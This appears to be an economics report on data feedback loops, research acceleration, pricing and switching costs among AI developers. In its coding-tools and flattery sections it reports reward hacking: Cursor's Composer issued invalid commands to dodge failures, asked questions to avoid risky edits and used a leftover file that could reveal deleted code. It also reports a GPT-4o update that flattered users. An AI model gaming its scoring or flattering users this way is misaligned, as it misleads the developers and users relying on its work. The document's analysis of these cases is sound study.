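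One experiment comes closer to isolating the value of usage data. Meta trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer conversations gave 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Data on annotators' choices also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 percent of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.5 percent in a batch from the end of December, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

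A large stock of old conversations therefore gives a leader little protection. In the model of Halaburda and colleagues, an entrant has a better chance when data lose their value quickly. The leader still collects the most new conversations, so it keeps an advantage for as long as it keeps its users.

Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may talk longer to a character either because they enjoy the conversation more or because the character has become better at prolonging it.

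### What coding tools learn from programmers

Programming provides a clearer signal than conversation because programmers keep code that works and change code that doesn't. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent used this signal to improve CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as people type.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted, corrected or ignored the suggestion. Another language model trims the result to a sensible length, and a further check removes faulty code and passwords. CodeBuddy then learns to suggest the programmer's final version straight away.

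Tencent's programmers accepted 25.7 percent of suggestions from a model trained without their corrections, and 35.7 percent after five months of work on the method. Among outside users, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent. Corrections by Tencent's own staff improved the product for outside users, which is across-user learning. A company with enough programmers of its own can therefore start the feedback loop before it has customers.

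Dong and colleagues call the result a "Strategic Moat". They argue that a better tool attracts more users, whose unusual problems help improve it further, and that this becomes the main barrier to competitors. Their figures give the claim limited support. The model learned from only 50,000 examples, whereas CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users made about 2.7 million requests a day. A rival with 500 equally active users would receive 2.7 million requests in 20 days. Tencent also kept the number of examples fixed during the five months, so the progress came from choosing and cleaning them better, which requires skilled engineers but not a growing number of users.

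In a separate test, increasing the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000 made the suggestions more similar to the code programmers had wanted, apart from a few outliers. Similarity was still improving at the end of that range. But the test didn't measure how many more suggestions people would accept, and a tool of modest size could collect 200,000 examples.

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, works on a larger scale and much faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how its suggestion tool, Tab, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

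0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model learns to make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor says most other developers release a new model every few months.

The new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent. If people had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. The main benefit is that programmers dismiss fewer unwanted suggestions, 49 instead of 70 in this example. This is useful, but it doesn't mean that Tab can write much more of their code.

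Acceptance rates can also mislead because maximising them can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub therefore began to count how much of the suggested code people kept. At Tencent, the acceptance rate rose by 39 percent, while the share of code written by AI rose by only 9 percent, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, on how people respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In tests on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. These are small gains from billions of words and symbols of usage. Because the signal is noisy, each round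 of training needs a lot of data, which favours a company with many users.

Composer also found ways to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor had excluded cases where Composer issued an invalid command from its training data, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later, it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. A large user base supplies the data for this kind of training, but people still have to check what the model learns from that data.

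### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings therefore played a part, but OpenAI did not establish how large a part.

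The GPT‑4o update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Meta ran into the same bias. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up learns to be effusive. People also wait for the final answer before rating, even when the chatbot asks a useful question, which teaches it to give long answers instead of asking. Meta used such signals only to help choose training examples, not as direct rewards.

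Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for raters' preference for flattery. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of an honest assessment of their business plan and 70 percent approve of a flattering one. With 50 ratings of each, the difference could easily be chance, and a cautious developer would ignore it. With 50,000 of each, the difference would be beyond doubt, and the developer would be more confident in training the model to flatter. More data reduces random error but not the bias. A learning curve based on approval can therefore rise while one based on quality falls.

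Having many users helped OpenAI discover its mistake. The problem was clear after two days of watching early usage and reading feedback. A smaller company with the same flawed tests might have taken longer to notice.

### Other ways to improve a model

Developers have several substitutes for usage data. Korinek and Vipra (2024) analyzed competition between developers of large language models in *Concentrating Intelligence* and concluded that user feedback has some value but is "not the main source of quality gains".

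Pretraining relies largely on text from the public internet, but high-quality text is running short and many publishers now refuse access. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collection software. These limits help companies such as Google and Meta, which have emails, videos and posts from their other services. A social network can therefore give its owner an advantage in AI even before anyone has used the owner's chatbot.

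*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute in the United States, argues that such advantages are overrated because newcomers can license data, buy them from brokers or generate them, and because suitable data matter more than large amounts. A system for recognising faces in a big American city, for example, would benefit more from 100,000 pictures of varied people than from a million of one group. The argument works well for general text, which many people own and are willing to sell. It is less convincing for records of how people use a particular product, since a company such as Cursor has no obvious reason to sell its rivals a list of the suggestions that programmers rejected.

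When a computer can check the answers, a developer may not need users at all. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this version was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous one. For one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result. Cursor can produce as many of these tasks as its computers can handle, at whatever difficulty the model needs.

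These tests have loopholes too. In one case, Composer found a leftover file that could reveal part of the deleted code. Still, the approach has been very productive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

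A developer can also ask a rival's model questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. If user feedback has improved the leader's answers, the rival gains some of that improvement without having those users, whereas a social platform has no similar way to copy a rival's network. A supplier can forbid distillation in its terms, but a rival needs little more than an account to try it. Developers also use the technique openly on their own models. Meta, for example, trained its character chatbot partly on replies written by a larger model.

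If usage data were essential, companies with few users should have much worse models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a test of this. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up with far fewer users than OpenAI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents, behind agents that scored 67 and 65. Its faster mode cost 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code at its most thorough setting.

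This is good evidence that a developer can get close to the leaders without a comparable number of users. But Cursor had plenty of its own usage data to add, and Moonshot could have learned from the outputs of more popular models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user numbers.

OpenAI's feedback from users was evidently not enough to keep other chatbot developers from catching up. In September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market, and its GPT-4 model had a clear technical lead. Just over a year later, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. One of them was Elon Musk's company xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. It had plenty of money and access to posts on X, but it had started with no chatbot users.

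### Revenue that buys computing power

Customers can strengthen a developer even if it learns nothing from their data, because their payments fund the next model. Korinek and Vipra describe AI models as a classic case of economies of scale. Training is expensive (the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023), while each additional answer costs little. Developers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and how well the model performs, so they can estimate roughly how much more spending will improve it.

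Suppose two developers each charge customers 100 euros a year and spend 60 euros of it on serving them. The first has 50 million customers, which leaves it 2 billion euros a year for training. The second has 5 million customers, which leaves it 200 million euros. If the first spends its money on a better model, it attracts more customers and can then afford a still larger model.

Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year over the previous 15 years. If that continues, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods can train today what the leader could have trained about 20 months ago. That is a long time for the many customers who want the best model available, though it may hardly matter to someone who wants help with emails.

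Rising costs also reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra see this as a push towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market most cheaply. But the market is growing, and they could not say whether training costs or expected profits would grow faster.

Several things slow this loop down. Competition may force prices down until little money is left for training. Running a chatbot also takes far more computing per customer than showing a photograph on a social platform, so new customers add to costs as well as revenue. Some of the money goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors according to one estimate from early 2024.

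A developer doesn't need to get its money from customers. By late 2024, Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising revenue. Cursor had the users before it had the computing power. It is now working with SpaceXAI, which has a very large data centre, to train a much bigger model from scratch with ten times as much computing power.

The revenue loop therefore works more like the newspaper in the first section than like a network. A customer of the leading developer gains from the other customers because their payments help finance a better model, but investors' money could finance it equally well. If a small developer raises enough money to build a better model, each customer can switch to it without waiting for others and get the full benefit immediately.

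### AI that speeds up AI research

The second loop depends little on customers. AI models can write the software and run some of the experiments used to develop their successors. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and argue that a company with better internal models will make faster progress on the next ones. The leader can keep extending its lead if progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

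A laboratory's lead can grow without new users if its models speed up its own research. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another, and each would need a year to build its next generation of models without AI. The leader's current model cuts this to six months, while the follower's slightly weaker one cuts it to eight. The leader finishes in month six, and the follower, which starts three months later, finishes in month eleven, so the gap grows from three months to five.

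It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in February that recent models seemed to make software developers noticeably faster, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. In a July report on research productivity, METR (2026) cited two estimates of the gain, about twofold and fourfold. Both were based on what people said about their own work and came with warnings from those who collected them. Anthropic also reported that one of its models had increased the amount of code its staff added to their projects eightfold, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

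Speeding up one part of a project also has a limited effect on the whole. If half of a 12-month project is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers, making everything else four times as fast shortens the project to 7.5 months, and even infinitely fast researchers could only shorten it to 6. Computing power therefore limits this loop too, which gives a developer with more revenue an advantage in both loops.

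In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Some people took the figures as a sign that the loop had started. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

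User ratings can explain little of this change, because developers measure pretraining loss before they use ratings to turn the model into an assistant. The figures are therefore strong evidence that a developer can improve its models very quickly by means other than user feedback, but much weaker evidence that AI did the research.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research all at once, along with computing power it had not previously been able to use well. The timing fits, but gw doesn't claim to have proved the explanation. If it is right, progress should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, whereas a loop in which AI improves AI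 could maintain or increase the pace.

Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in response to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code for users.

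Rivals can benefit from the leader's progress in a way that rivals of a network cannot. Once the leader sells its new model, researchers at other laboratories can use it. In the example, the follower would then work as fast as the leader, and the gap would stop growing. The leader's advantage depends on how long it keeps its best model to itself and how much better that model is than the one on sale. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by ensuring that outsiders get quick access to the leading companies' best tools and by requiring companies to share research results.

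Developers may also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it is better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures and argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Such limits would restrain the leader most if the others had not yet reached them.

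If AI comes to do most of the research and there are no such limits, a small lead could become harder to overcome than an established network. A new social network can succeed by persuading a group of friends to move. If an AI company's customers moved to a rival, the company would lose revenue, but its researchers would still have the better model.

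## Market records: prices, switching and shares among AI services

If usage data gave leading AI companies a lasting advantage, they should be able to keep prices well above costs without losing customers. The prices of most AI models fell sharply in 2026. Yet that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it spent only about 15 cents serving customers for every dollar they paid.

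### The price of a given level of ability

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a small piece of text. They pay one rate for text the model reads, a higher one for text it writes, and a much lower one for "cached" text, which it has already read in the same conversation. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so most of the text it processes is cached.

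*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices the two companies announced between June and September. The table shows some of them in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical programming task with 9.8 million cached input tokens, 150,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

| Model | Announced | Reading | Writing | Cached | Example task |
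|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $7.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | 26 June | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $6.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $6.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $50 | $1 | $13.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $3.56 |
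| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.78 |

Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, the cost of doing the task that well fell from $13.80 to $1.78 in 26 days. The quality comparison is one programmer's impression, but Sol could use seven times as many tokens as Astra and still be cheaper.

The price of the best model, by contrast, rose. OpenAI's most capable model for outside developers was GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Astra in September, and the example task cost nearly twice as much on Astra. Some customers evidently pay a large premium for the best model, but this premium was hard to justify once a much cheaper model had caught up.

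OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed price cuts to lower costs. OpenAI credited better methods of running its models and caching text (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). In July, it had said that GPT-5.6 itself helped make its systems more efficient (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*).

Woolf puts more weight on competition. In OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost, GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the 80 percent price cut OpenAI made in July. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) likewise described American companies competing with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers increasingly wary of the bills. The two explanations are compatible, because lower costs make a price cut affordable and competition determines how much of the saving customers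 get.

### What Anthropic earns

A company can have pricing power even while its prices fall, if its costs fall faster, so margins are better evidence than prices. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Customers therefore paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them.

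That margin is weaker evidence of pricing power than it would be in a business with few other costs, because Anthropic also has to pay to develop new models. A company that charged only the cost of answering questions could never pay for training. The next table includes all of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. It combines figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) and *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026).

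| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to two expenses. It spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, at much higher rates than under its long contracts, and took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The loss is therefore not a sign of weak prices. Excluding the donations and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

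Between those two quarters, price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only 3 or 4 percent of what revenue would otherwise have been, but Anthropic announced the cuts on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, so they affected at most one month of the quarter. The fourth quarter will be a better test of whether margins stay high after the cuts.

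Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it sells, or its revenue and costs per token. Without those numbers, outsiders can't separate growth in use from changes in the average price customers pay. They want US regulators to require such figures from every large AI developer, much as oil companies must report their output and the average price of a barrel.

OpenAI, by contrast, spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in during 2025. Its accounts for the year, which became public through the press, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Both companies may one day have considerable pricing power, but neither has yet shown steady profits after paying for its next models.

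### Shares among consumers and businesses

ChatGPT still led the consumer market at the start of 2026, but by less than a year earlier. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites at about 87 percent in January 2025 and 65 percent a year later. Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to 22 percent over the same period, and Claude had about 2 percent. These figures leave out phone apps and the AI answers in Google's search results.

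ChatGPT kept growing as its share fell. OpenAI reported about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Many of Gemini's users were therefore probably new to chatbots or using both services, rather than switching from ChatGPT. Gemini's rise also partly reflects Google's ability to offer it to people who already used Google's search engine and phones.

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimates that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business spending on language models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's estimated share fell from 50 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Open-weight models had 11 percent of business use in 2025, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and based its estimates largely on a survey, so the exact figures deserve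 some caution.

Anthropic's accounts support the direction of the change. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI earned in all of 2025. About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage.

OpenAI lost its lead among businesses despite having by far the most users. However, the relevant data may come from a particular kind of work, and Anthropic may have learned more from programmers than OpenAI learned from a much larger and more varied public.

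### How easily customers move

Andrey Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one connection. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some of these models drew demand from rivals, while others mainly brought in new use. Many apps used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for suppliers to keep some pricing power despite rapid technical progress.

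OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its customers are probably more willing to switch than most. It has also become less typical of the market. Woolf described it in October 2026 as the place to go for open-weight models, so its data is weak evidence about a bank that buys Claude under a company-wide contract.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that, in the short run, use rises by a slightly larger percentage than price falls. A 10 percent price cut would therefore leave a supplier's revenue almost unchanged at first, while the extra use would add to its computing costs. Companies that cut prices by half or more must have lower costs, or expect customers to respond much more strongly over time.

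Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. More than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers who buy there may be able to switch models without changing supplier, which would reduce the paperwork.

Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which it would have little reason to do if its customers had nowhere else to go. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the following three months.

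Existing customers have nevertheless increased their spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, so customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900.

High retention of this kind doesn't show that customers are captive. If ten customers each spent $100 last year, and this year four left and the other six spent $1,500 each, retention is 900 percent. Those six may also be spending just as much with OpenAI.

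The third quarter was a small natural test of switching, because many users thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connected this to the slowdown in the company's revenue growth, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. He also mentioned claims that demand is seasonal. Growth would have slowed at some point anyway, and revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so customers seem to have put new spending elsewhere more than they left Claude.

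Some companies were also questioning their total spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported cost savings from AI below 10 percent. Even a supplier without close rivals can't charge customers more than its service is worth to them.

### What could hold users

If all users switch services at once, any loss caused by a network effect disappears, but switching costs remain. The result below applies this test to the features of AI services.

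| Feature | Mechanism | If everybody moved together |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conversations | Within-user learning | Each user would still lose it |
| A system customised for one business | Within-user learning | The business would still have to rebuild it |
| Connections to email, calendars and databases | Ordinary switching cost | Each user would still have to reconnect them |
| Habit and brand | Ordinary switching cost, or beliefs about quality | Users would still have to get used to the new service |
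| Shared workspaces and group chats | Network effect | Users would find each other on the new service |
| Apps from outside developers | Cross-side network effect | Developers would follow the users |

Network effects among AI services are weak. A company can order its staff to move to a new shared workspace. Friends in a ChatGPT group chat already know each other, so they can start another chat on a different service, as people do with video meetings. Developers can offer the same app on several services. Most people use a chatbot alone, so it hardly matters to them which one their friends prefer.

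Memory is a more plausible source of lock-in. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls it the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created. An assistant that remembers a user's goals, preferences and writing style needs less explanation and gives more relevant answers the longer they use it. Brcic calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and expects it to produce a winner-takes-all market.

The name is misleading, because the memory would be just as useful if nobody else used the assistant. Memory helps a company keep its existing users but doesn't help it win new ones. If half the population has years of history with ChatGPT and the other half with Gemini, both services may keep their users indefinitely without either taking the whole market.

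Brcic also argues that the value of an assistant's memory grows faster than its size, by analogy with Metcalfe's and Reed's laws. An assistant that knows 100 facts about a user can combine them in 4,950 pairs, and one that knows 200 can combine them in 19,900. But most of those pairs are useless, just as most people in a large telephone network never call each other. Knowing the user's job and languages will improve many answers, whereas the two-hundredth fact may never matter. Facts also go out of date when the user changes jobs or moves house.

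The evidence in *The Memory Wars* is Brcic's own experience. An assistant gave him a useful analysis of his blind spots, and he came to prefer it for complex tasks over assistants that had less information about him. He acknowledges that researchers still need to measure how value grows with memory, and suggests comparing how long users keep using assistants that have memory and those that don't.

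Much of a chatbot's memory is also easy to move because it is text. A user can ask her old assistant to list what it has stored about her and paste the list into a new one. This won't transfer everything, especially conclusions the company stores but doesn't show her, and Brcic sensibly proposes a right to take the full record. A transfer also wouldn't help much if she has become attached to the assistant itself, as some users of companion apps have.

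### Openness and the cost of leaving

Businesses face a related problem when they build a product on somebody else's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyzes a hypothetical market in which an established developer sets a fee and chooses how open to be, meaning how much information, software and access it publishes to help others adapt its model. Another company then builds a product on that model, and a year later a rival developer offers a different model.

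Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, which encourages use. But published tools and settings may also work with the rival's model, which makes switching easier too. A company that has run a product on one model for a year has a reason to stay, because it knows that model's strengths and faults.

In a simplified case, the two models are equally good and have the same fee, and adapting either from scratch costs €100,000. In the second year, the company's experience saves it €20,000 if it stays, while full openness would save it €40,000 if it moves. The developer would lose this customer if it were fully open, but keep it if it were at most half open. If experience were worth €30,000, the developer could be up to three-quarters open and still keep the customer.

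Xu and colleagues find that the developer has three possible strategies:

- **Harvest.** If experience is worth little, it is fully open and charges a high fee, knowing that the customer will leave.
- **Defend.** If experience is worth more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving expensive.
- **Dominate.** If experience is worth a great deal, it lowers the fee so that the customer uses the model heavily. The customer then learns so much about the model that it stays even though the developer publishes more.

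A low price can therefore be a way to lock customers in later. This means a rule requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that would have charged a low fee can no longer expect to keep its customer, so it raises the fee while it can. The customer may then adapt and use the model less than before. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss exceeds the later gain from switching to the rival more easily. The trap can disappear if much of the customer's experience carries over to other models.

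They call this learning a data flywheel, but in their theory the underlying model never improves. All the learning is specific to one customer, so it creates a switching cost but has no bearing on whether a popular model improves faster.

How much experience with one model carries over to another has to be measured. Woolf writes that programmers can try a new model by flicking a switch in their software or changing one line of text, and sees little protection for any supplier. Those programmers use coding tools designed to work with many models. A hospital that has spent months checking how one model handles patient records would have to repeat much of that work to switch, even if connecting the new model took five minutes.

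### Weak loop or young market

The record so far fits a weak data feedback loop. OpenAI lost its lead among businesses, cheaper models caught up with expensive ones within weeks, and customers use several suppliers. Even Anthropic does not seem to be relying on such a loop. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core strategy is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that strategy fails.

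But a strong loop would also produce low prices at an early stage. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm that expects to learn from its customers sells to them below cost at first. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 interprets OpenAI's price cuts as an attempt to win usage and build an ecosystem around its models (*OpenAI，新模型价格砍半*, 2026). It also relays market reports that OpenAI expects to use up to $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. Spending on that scale makes more sense if the company expects to charge more later.

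This second explanation fits Anthropic less well. The company already charges several times what it costs to serve its customers, so it is hardly using below-cost prices to win their loyalty. If its margin stays near 85 percent after rivals of similar quality have cut their prices, something other than quality must be keeping its customers from switching.

Advertising may show how much power OpenAI has over users who pay nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to keep the advertisements separate from the answers. Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

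Advertising gives a chatbot the same one-way cross-side network effect that a social platform has, but it doesn't give users a new reason to stay. The first advertisements don't prove pricing power either, since radio stations with many competitors also carry them. Evidence of pricing power will come when OpenAI raises the ad load, because ChatGPT users who find the advertisements annoying can ask Gemini their next question without losing touch with anyone or closing their accounts.

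OpenAI could estimate its pricing power by showing more advertisements to a random group of users. Such a test can exaggerate a social platform's pricing power because the platform's users depend on each other. Chatbot users do so much less, so a small group's response should be a good guide to everyone's. A holdout experiment that switched off memory for some users would show how much of their loyalty depends on it.

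If a company raises its prices and keeps its existing customers but attracts no new ones, switching costs are the likely reason. If new customers also choose it over cheaper rivals, they must think it is better, and the next question is whether its usage data made it better. A strong data feedback loop would widen the quality gap between the most used service and its rivals over time, unless the rivals spent much more on research and computing.

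Investors will probably force another test of pricing power. If they become less willing to cover losses, prices may rise across the industry simply because every developer has to pay its bills. Stronger evidence of pricing power would be one company raising its prices and keeping its customers while equally good rivals kept their prices low.
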